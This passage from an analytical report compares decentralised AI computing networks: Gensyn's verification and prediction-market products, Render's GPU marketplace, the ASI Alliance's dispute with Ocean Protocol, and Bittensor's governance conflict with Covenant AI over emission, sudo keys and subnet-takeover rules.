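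Gensyn has since built RepOps into a product, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). According to Gensyn's documentation from November 2026, REE runs models of up to 72 billion parameters, split across several GPUs if necessary, and issues a receipt tying the output to the model and the prompt. To verify a receipt, someone else runs the same prompt through the same model and compares the outputs. Repeating the run without Verde's search is reasonable for a single answer because running a model once takes little computation. Receipts from older versions of REE may fail on newer ones. Parts of the software are also proprietary, so a checker has to trust code from Gensyn.

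REE covers running models, not training them. For training, Gensyn has announced open-1b, which it presents as proof that outsiders can audit how a model was made. Gensyn is now training a successor, open-8b.

### RL Swarm

Gensyn's best-known experiment, RL Swarm, let owners of ordinary computers train small models together by reinforcement learning. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. Each machine trains its own model on problems whose answers software can check. It sends the other machines some of its problems, the correct answers and its model's attempts, all as plain text. The others can train on these attempts as if their own models had written them. A slow connection is enough, and the models can differ. A swarm produces one model per member, whereas INTELLECT-2 used all its contributors' answers to improve a single model.

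In the controlled test, the team trained eight copies of Qwen2.5, each with half a billion parameters, on nine kinds of puzzle for 2,000 rounds. Each copy trained on eight questions a round, with eight attempts at each, and the team varied how many of those questions, with their attempts, came from other copies.

| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | |
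| 6 | 2 | 854 | 52.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 68.4% |

With six borrowed questions, performance fluctuated during training. Amico and colleagues think good models were picking up weaker models' answers and too few fresh attempts were entering the pool.

Part of the gain may come from filtering questions rather than from sharing. A model learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts earn the same mark, because training works by favouring better attempts over worse ones. The copies that shared removed such questions from the common pool before choosing from it, but the copies that worked alone had to use every question they drew. No group filtered its questions without sharing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of filtering from that of sharing.

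A public demonstration with thousands of volunteers gives some reason to think the filtering matters. Models in the demonstration picked questions from the pool at random, including useless ones. Qwen2.5 still did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, but Qwen3, a slightly larger and stronger model, did equally well either way. Amico and colleagues suggest that better selection might help stronger models too.

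RL Swarm also did not use Verde. Each machine itself graded the attempts it borrowed, but against an answer that the sender had supplied, and the team left dishonest senders to later work. Gensyn has since archived the project, and no official swarms are running, according to its documentation.

### From computing market to prediction market

Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, told CoinDesk (2025) that as a researcher a decade earlier he had too few GPUs to run his experiments, while Google had thousands. He founded Gensyn with Harry Grieve in 2020. Entrepreneur First, the start-up programme where they met, describes the plan as a marketplace in which developers send training jobs to underused hardware anywhere, from laptops to data centres, and software checks the work and handles payment.

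Gensyn opened a public test network in March 2025, but its flagship product is now Delphi, where people bet on the outcomes of events. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) explains that the creator of a market chooses an AI model at the outset to decide the result, and cannot switch models later. Anyone can then rerun the decision with REE. The creator earns 1.5% of the trading volume. Gensyn's network takes another 0.5% and uses it to buy its own token, then destroys part of what it buys.

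Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile from May 2026, says the main network launched on 22 April 2026, the same day as Delphi. The Block reported that day that the main network was still some weeks away, but Binance's account is more recent. The token, AIGENSYN, launched on 29 April with a fixed supply of 10 billion, of which 13% was in circulation at the start. Bittensor for now pays for work with newly created tokens, but Gensyn's fixed supply means it cannot do so indefinitely and will need fees once its reserves run out.

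There is little sign of those fees. The profile reports that one sports market on the test network drew more than 87,000 traders and $4.88 million in volume, but according to Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, they were trading test tokens. Even in real money, that volume would have earned the network only about $24,000. Binance says the network also supports training and running models, but gives no figures for paying customers. Gensyn's documentation covers a messaging layer for AI agents, software for trading on Delphi, and REE, but no market for computing time. The company's home page now gives its mission as *machines that predict the future*. So Gensyn has delivered a method for checking computation, but not yet the market it was meant for.

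### Correct work and useful work

On Delphi, REE can show that the chosen model gave a certain answer, but not that the answer is true. If the model misreads a match report and names the wrong winner, every rerun will repeat the mistake. Verde has the same limit when it checks training. The customer has to choose the model, the data and the settings in advance, and if the settings are bad, a provider who follows them exactly will return a useless model and still earn full pay.

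Bittensor's validators can refuse to pay for useless work. Gauntlet, for example, scores updates by how much they improve the model. A miner who finds a better way to train can earn more, and the customer doesn't have to know the best method beforehand. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes an earlier run that paid participants real money on this basis to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

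The drawback of Bittensor's approach is that it depends entirely on the scorers, because under Yuma Consensus a majority of the stake controls a subnet's pay. With Gensyn's Verde, one honest provider can defeat any number of dishonest ones, and the referee doesn't have to judge quality. This contrast follows from the designs, and neither project appears to have publicly criticized the other over it.

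In practice the two approaches overlap, because validators on Bittensor's subnet IOTA already repeat miners' work. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes another case, a reinforcement-learning system in which miners generate answers and validators verify them. Gensyn's operators would let IOTA's validators require an exact match instead of a close one, which would make cheating harder but slow the computation. The validators would still need another way to decide which work was worth ordering.

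### Render's market for machine time

Render's original customers could judge the work by looking at it. OTOY, the company behind the 3D rendering program OctaneRender, founded the network in 2017 and opened it in 2020, according to DEXTools' *What Is Render Network (RNDR/RENDER)?*. Rendering turns a 3D scene into pictures by calculating how light falls on it. An artist sends in a scene, GPU owners ("node operators") render it, and the artist gets the frames. A film needs many thousands of frames, and separate machines can compute them without exchanging data, so the slow connections that hamper distributed training hardly matter.

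Customers pay in Render's token, RENDER. According to MEXC's *Render (RENDER) Tokenomics*, the network takes a 5% fee and burns the rest, which permanently destroys those tokens. If a job costs $100 and a token is worth $2, the customer pays 50 tokens, of which 2.5 go to the fee and 47.5 are burned. Operators receive newly minted tokens instead. The Render Network Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the Foundation, a non-profit, is responsible for overseeing both the burning and the minting. The total supply shrinks if the network burns more tokens than it mints and grows if it burns fewer. When the supply grows, token holders subsidise the operators through dilution, much as TAO holders subsidise miners.

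Render's method of checking its operators is harder to establish. According to Own Your Mind, an anonymous site that rates technology projects, OTOY keeps secret both the software that assigns jobs and the system that tracks operators' reputations. An artist can see that a frame is missing or broken, but a customer who orders text from an AI model cannot as easily tell that a cheaper model wrote it. Render has no publicly documented equivalent of Prime Intellect's TOPLOC.

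This matters more as Render moves into AI. In 2024 its token holders approved a proposal to open the network to AI and general computing, and in December 2025 it launched Dispersed, a service for AI work. A later proposal brought in 60,000 GPUs from another network, Salad, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Render Network Growth Traditional Finance Ignores* (May 2026). The same article says that Render has produced 71 million frames so far and that AI makes up 35–40% of its work.

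The most quoted sign of Render's growth is the number of tokens burned. BlockEden.xyz (2026), citing the Foundation, reports 139,924 for the first nine months of 2024 and 530,171 for the same months of 2025, an increase of 279%. This probably overstates the growth in work, because a job priced in dollars burns more tokens when the token is cheap, and by May 2026 RENDER had fallen 86% from its March 2024 peak. If the average price halved between the two periods, for example, spending rose by only 89%. Solana Compass's machine-generated notes on the Foundation's late 2025 keynote report that the GPU marketplace grew by 87% in a year.

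At the May 2026 price of $1.82, the tokens burned in those nine months of 2025 would be worth just under $1 million, which is small compared with the roughly $944 million value of all the tokens in circulation. About 1,140 of 5,600 nodes handle jobs in a given quarter, according to BlockEden.xyz, so the network seems to lack customers more than machines.

Render sells machine time to customers, who choose the work and bring a finished scene or an existing model. Unlike Covenant's miners, Render's operators do not build a model together, and their pay does not depend on how their results rank against one another. Render therefore needs nothing like Yuma Consensus. It also has no way to reward an operator for finding a better method, and the work does not produce a model that the network owns.

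Ordinary cloud companies already rent out GPUs, with contracts and support when a job fails, so one could object that a network like Render merely resells the same capacity with a token attached. The Salad deal fits that description, since those GPUs already belonged to another network. So does Render's plan to offer Nvidia's H200, a standard data-centre chip.

Render does not seem to have answered the objection directly. The closest the keynote comes is an example of artworks that the network rendered in a week and that would have taken more than two years on a high-end desktop. This shows the value of using a hundred machines at once, which a cloud company can also supply. A better argument would be that people can lend the idle gaming cards in their homes at little cost, so Render could undercut cloud companies on jobs that don't need data-centre hardware. To show this, Render would have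 to publish prices for the same job on its network and on a cloud, including the cost of failed or repeated work.

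## Who controls the ASI Alliance and Bittensor

Prime Intellect and Gensyn are companies, and a foundation oversees Render's token. The ASI Alliance and Bittensor both present themselves as alternatives to AI controlled by a few owners, so who can make decisions for everyone else matters more. Each lost a prominent member in a public quarrel. Ocean Protocol left the ASI Alliance on 9 October 2025, and Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026.

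### The ASI Alliance

Three older projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in March 2024. Fetch.ai makes software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. SingularityNET offers AI services and supports research on artificial general intelligence by its chief executive, Ben Goertzel. Ocean Protocol builds markets for data.

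The three merged their tokens by adopting Fetch.ai's token, FET, as the common one, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could exchange them for FET at fixed rates, about 0.433 FET for one OCEAN. Conversion was voluntary, and the old tokens stayed valid. While the offer stood, it tied the prices of OCEAN and FET together, because no one would sell an OCEAN for much less than the FET it could be exchanged for. Ergin's *Ocean Protocol Foundation Reshapes Strategy by Exiting AI Alliance* (2025) reports that holders had converted 81% of all OCEAN by the time Ocean left.

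The alliance's organisations stayed separate but became members of a company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, and appointed directors to its board. The alliance depends on its members agreeing, and a member that disagrees can resign. Bittensor's subnets have no such board and compete for their places. When all 128 places are full, a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest average alpha price, as FalconX explains. Subnets cannot be removed in their first four months, and holders of a removed subnet's alpha get TAO back.

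Ocean left the alliance with immediate effect, withdrawing its directors and saying that it wanted control over its own token. *Ocean Protocol Exits ASI Alliance* (Bùi, 2025) reports that Ocean planned to buy back and destroy OCEAN tokens. According to Forkast's summary of Ocean's public account, Ocean left because of pressure from Fetch.ai to convert tokens. The alliance at first called such departures natural in a collaboration. Its board then took a harder line, and the alliance announced that it was seeking legal advice about Ocean's conduct.

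The quarrel soon turned to a large block of OCEAN. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain transactions, accused Ocean of selling more than $100 million worth of FET after the merger. According to Unchained, the firm's data suggest that Ocean converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, then worth $191 million. By 14 October 2025, nearly 270 million of those FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a dealer that arranges private sales. Such transfers usually come before a sale but don't prove one. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of making the transfers without authority.

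On 4 November 2025, Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in New York against Ocean's foundation, two related bodies and three founders. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, they claim that Ocean promised to keep hundreds of millions of "community" tokens for rewards from OceanDAO, a fund meant to run independently of the founders. According to the complaint's timeline in MEXC's *Fetch has sued Ocean and its founders* (2025), Ocean allegedly moved OceanDAO's assets to a company in the Cayman Islands in late June, began converting them to FET in early July, sold most of the FET and left the alliance in October.

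The case seems to depend on who owned the tokens. Under the merger, every OCEAN holder could convert to FET, and FET has no rule against selling, so if the tokens belonged to Ocean, it did on a large scale what any holder could do. But if Ocean had promised them to the community, the founders may have had no right to convert them. There is no sign of a ruling yet.

Fetch.ai and SingularityNET remain in the alliance. Its members have shared a token for more than two years but are still building ASI:Chain, a shared blockchain on which to combine their work. Goertzel wants programs on ASI:Chain to use MeTTa, the language SingularityNET also uses for its research on general intelligence. Forkast reported in 2026 that ASI:Chain was still a trial network for developers, and that MeTTa was proving hard to reconcile with agent software written in Python.

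### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's most valuable subnets. Templar (Subnet 3) trained Covenant-72B, Basilica (39) supplied computing power and Grail (81) handled later stages of training. The company's founder, Sam Dare, had worked at the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. On 9 April 2026 Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor and called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Dare made four accusations against Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who answered them the next day. Steeves's replies below come from The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

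| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emission to Covenant's subnets. | He cannot suspend emission. He sold some of his alpha because the subnets were not running and were withholding nearly all their miners' pay. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels. | He stopped Dare for a time from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power. Dare never lost the moderator role. |
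| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure (declared it obsolete) on his own authority. | He was not sure what this meant. Dare had deprecated the team's channels himself. |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team. | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the right to trade. |

Steeves admitted selling alpha and restricting Dare's moderation, but disputed the scale and the motive. Restricting Dare's moderation required a power over the chat server that ordinary TAO holders don't have. The sales required no special power, but they could still have cut the subnets' emission.

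In April 2026 Bittensor was still using Taoflow, which based emission on a subnet's net inflow of TAO. FalconX describes a moving average of about 87 days. With the usual weighting for such an average, each new day counts for 2/88, or about 2.3%. Suppose a subnet has long had a net inflow of 30 TAO a day, and a large holder then sells alpha for 1,000 TAO in one day. That day's net flow is −970 TAO, and the new average is

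$$\frac{86}{88}\times 30+\frac{2}{88}\times(-970)\approx 7.3$$

The average has fallen by three-quarters, and the subnet's share of emission falls with it. If the old inflow then continues, half of the loss remains a month later. Miners, validators and the owner still receive alpha, but the sale has lowered its price and less new TAO enters the pool to support it.

Dare's first and fourth accusations may therefore describe the same event. It is unclear whether Steeves sold enough to explain the lost emission. The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that a fellow subnet owner known as Fish, who took Steeves's side, put the sales at about 5% of Steeves's tokens. That is a different measure from Steeves's 1%, and neither figure is an amount in TAO. If the network's keyholders had suspended emission directly, their order would be on the public ledger, and neither The Block nor The TAO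 Daily cites one. On this evidence, Steeves's account of the emission is more likely, but it still means that a rich early holder could cut a subnet's income during an argument with its owner.

Covenant AI then sold its own alpha for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. The TAO Daily found two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement. FalconX reports that the price of the three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. By the same arithmetic as above, sales of that size would lower the three subnets' averages by a combined 850 TAO a day, when the whole network was issuing about 3,600 TAO a day. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, recovered to $294 and later fell to about $262, 22% below its starting price.

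Many in the community concluded that the statement was a cover for cashing out. Fish said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and had given Dare the key to Templar for nothing. FalconX is too generous in writing that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, because most of the replies are one party's word. The timing of the sale counts against Covenant AI, since its investors had no chance to sell first, but it has no bearing on whether Dare was right about who controls the network.

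Covenant AI said it would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere and announce new projects. Steeves alleged that Dare was raising money on the strength of Templar's results. Other people have taken up the abandoned subnets. FalconX reports an attempt on Subnet 3 to train a 1-billion-parameter model, far smaller than Covenant-72B. By late May, a list accompanying The TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here’s how to track which subnets are locking up* showed Subnet 39 under a new name, Cathedral.

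### Who can change Bittensor's rules

Dare's broadest charge is that Steeves effectively controls the Triumvirate, the three keyholders who can replace the blockchain's software and change its settings, a power programmers call "sudo". Steeves did not answer this charge. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, all three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation. A "senate" of large validators once had a vote, but Bittensor has removed the senate from the software, and there is no voting on the blockchain today.

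The most specific evidence for Dare's charge comes from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of the exit. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* summarises its analysis of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026. Tao Papers claims that 38 of them were proposed, first signed and deployed from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders added their signatures within minutes. The timing of the site's launch suggests it had a side in the dispute. Even if the count is right, the other keyholders may have signed quickly because they obey Steeves or because they had already agreed on the upgrades in private, but in either case people outside that small group had no say.

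Two months before Dare's accusation, Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive. The TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* (Const is Steeves's online name) quotes him as saying he would still write the blockchain's code, "just not with the same legal authority". In May he said the foundation would dissolve, according to The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. In mid-2026, Bittensor's documentation still described the keys as the foundation's. It did not name the three people or explain who would hold the keys after a dissolution.

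The code has moved twice. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* reports that on 2 April 2026 the foundation handed nine collections of code, including the main tools for using the network, to a new organisation named Latent 11. By July Bittensor's developers had brought the code for the blockchain, the tools and the website together under another account, RaoFoundation, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The account's page lists no public members. Whoever runs the account can prepare an upgrade, but the keyholders must sign it before it takes effect. Arbos describes an automatic check that the signed software is identical to what the published code produces. The check protects against tampering but gives nobody outside the group a way to refuse an upgrade.

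Bittensor has designed a voting system to replace this arrangement, and work on it began before Covenant AI left. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, one of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change. If two of the Triumvirate's three members approve it within seven days, it goes to a review group of at most 32 voters. Sixteen seats are for the accounts with the most stake and 16 for the owners of the subnets with the highest alpha prices, and both sets rotate every 60 days. Reviewers have between 24 and 48 hours to vote. If at least 75% vote in favour, the change takes effect immediately, and if at least 51% vote against, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

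With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to stop a change. Reviewers could not propose changes or revive ones the Triumvirate had rejected. Replacing a member of the Triumvirate would have to go through the same process, so at least two of the three sitting members would have to vote for it. The design would give large holders and successful subnet owners a veto, which they lack now, but the Triumvirate would still control what comes to a vote. Seats go to accounts, not people, so someone with several large accounts might hold more than one seat.

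The voting system does not appear to be in use yet. In May, Steeves promised it for "this summer". In August, Bittensor's plan still included a warning that the live network did not have it. A November copy of Bittensor's release list covers the upgrades up to October and the next one planned, none of which introduces the system. The target for full decentralisation has also moved, from the end of 2026 in FalconX's account to December 2027 in Value The Markets' *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization*.

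### Conviction

Bittensor acted faster on subnet ownership. Covenant AI had left but still held its owner keys, so it kept collecting the owner's 18% of emission. The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* reports that Steeves proposed conviction to fix this. Under conviction, holders lock up alpha in support of an account, whose score grows while the alpha stays locked, and the account with the highest score can take over the subnet. According to Index.vn, Steeves said an early form of the idea was among the last things Dare worked on at the foundation.

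For a permanent lock of $m$ alpha, the score after $t$ days is

$$c(t)=m\left(1-e^{-t/43}\right)$$

The score of locked alpha reaches 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 90% after about 100. The default lock gradually releases the alpha, so its score rises for a while and then falls. Alpha locked in support of the current owner's account counts in full immediately.

Under the first version of the rule, in July 2026, a subnet more than a year old went to the highest scorer once the scores of all accounts together exceeded 10% of its alpha. Alpha that the owner locked in self-defence also counted towards the 10%, so it could help a challenger take over. On a subnet with 8 million alpha, for example, an owner with a score of 250,000 and a challenger with 560,000 would together pass the threshold of 800,000, and the challenger would win. Without the owner's lock, the challenger would have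 fallen short of the threshold.

In August Bittensor made it harder to take over a subnet. A challenger's account must now, by itself, have a score higher than the owner's and above 18% of the subnet's alpha, excluding alpha that the network owns or has destroyed. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates that the change raised the median cost of a takeover from 1,765 to 3,915 TAO across the 88 subnets old enough to be eligible. On 21 of them, nobody could buy enough alpha from the pool at any price. The owner's account had the highest score on all 88.

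Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, which still gave the 18% rule in November, gives the example of a hypothetical subnet where the threshold is 1.08 million alpha. A challenger who permanently locks 1.2 million needs about 100 days to pass it, and anyone can watch the score rise. The owner, who has locked 250,000, can end the attempt at any time before then by locking about 950,000 more. An owner who watches the score and has enough alpha is therefore safe, unlike one who has sold everything and left, as Covenant AI did.

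At the community meeting, the biggest worry was that a rich holder might seize a subnet to sabotage it. Steeves replied that the attacker's alpha would be locked while everyone else could sell, leaving the attacker with tokens that had lost their value. That should deter someone who wants a profit, but a competitor might accept the loss. The TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search* reports that a participant called Striker also objected that conviction punishes founders, who often keep only 9–12% of emission after paying their investors, and that owners could get around it by locking the minimum. FalconX adds that an owner could sell locked tokens privately for later delivery. Steeves presented such sales as a legitimate way for teams to raise money, but they would also let an owner cash out while appearing committed.

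Conviction mainly addresses investors' complaint against Covenant AI. It doesn't directly address any of Dare's four complaints against Steeves. A large holder can still sell unlocked alpha, and a big enough sale still reduces a subnet's share of emission because emission has depended on alpha prices again since June. Chat channels are outside the blockchain. Dare's complaint about infrastructure was too vague for any rule to settle, though a subnet's owner can now at least see a challenge coming and know what it takes to defeat it.

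Conviction also doesn't address the charge that Steeves left unanswered. Takeovers could not begin without a sudo order, and governance also sets how fast the scores grow. A software upgrade changed the rule from 10% to 18% within about a month, without a binding vote by subnet owners or alpha holders.
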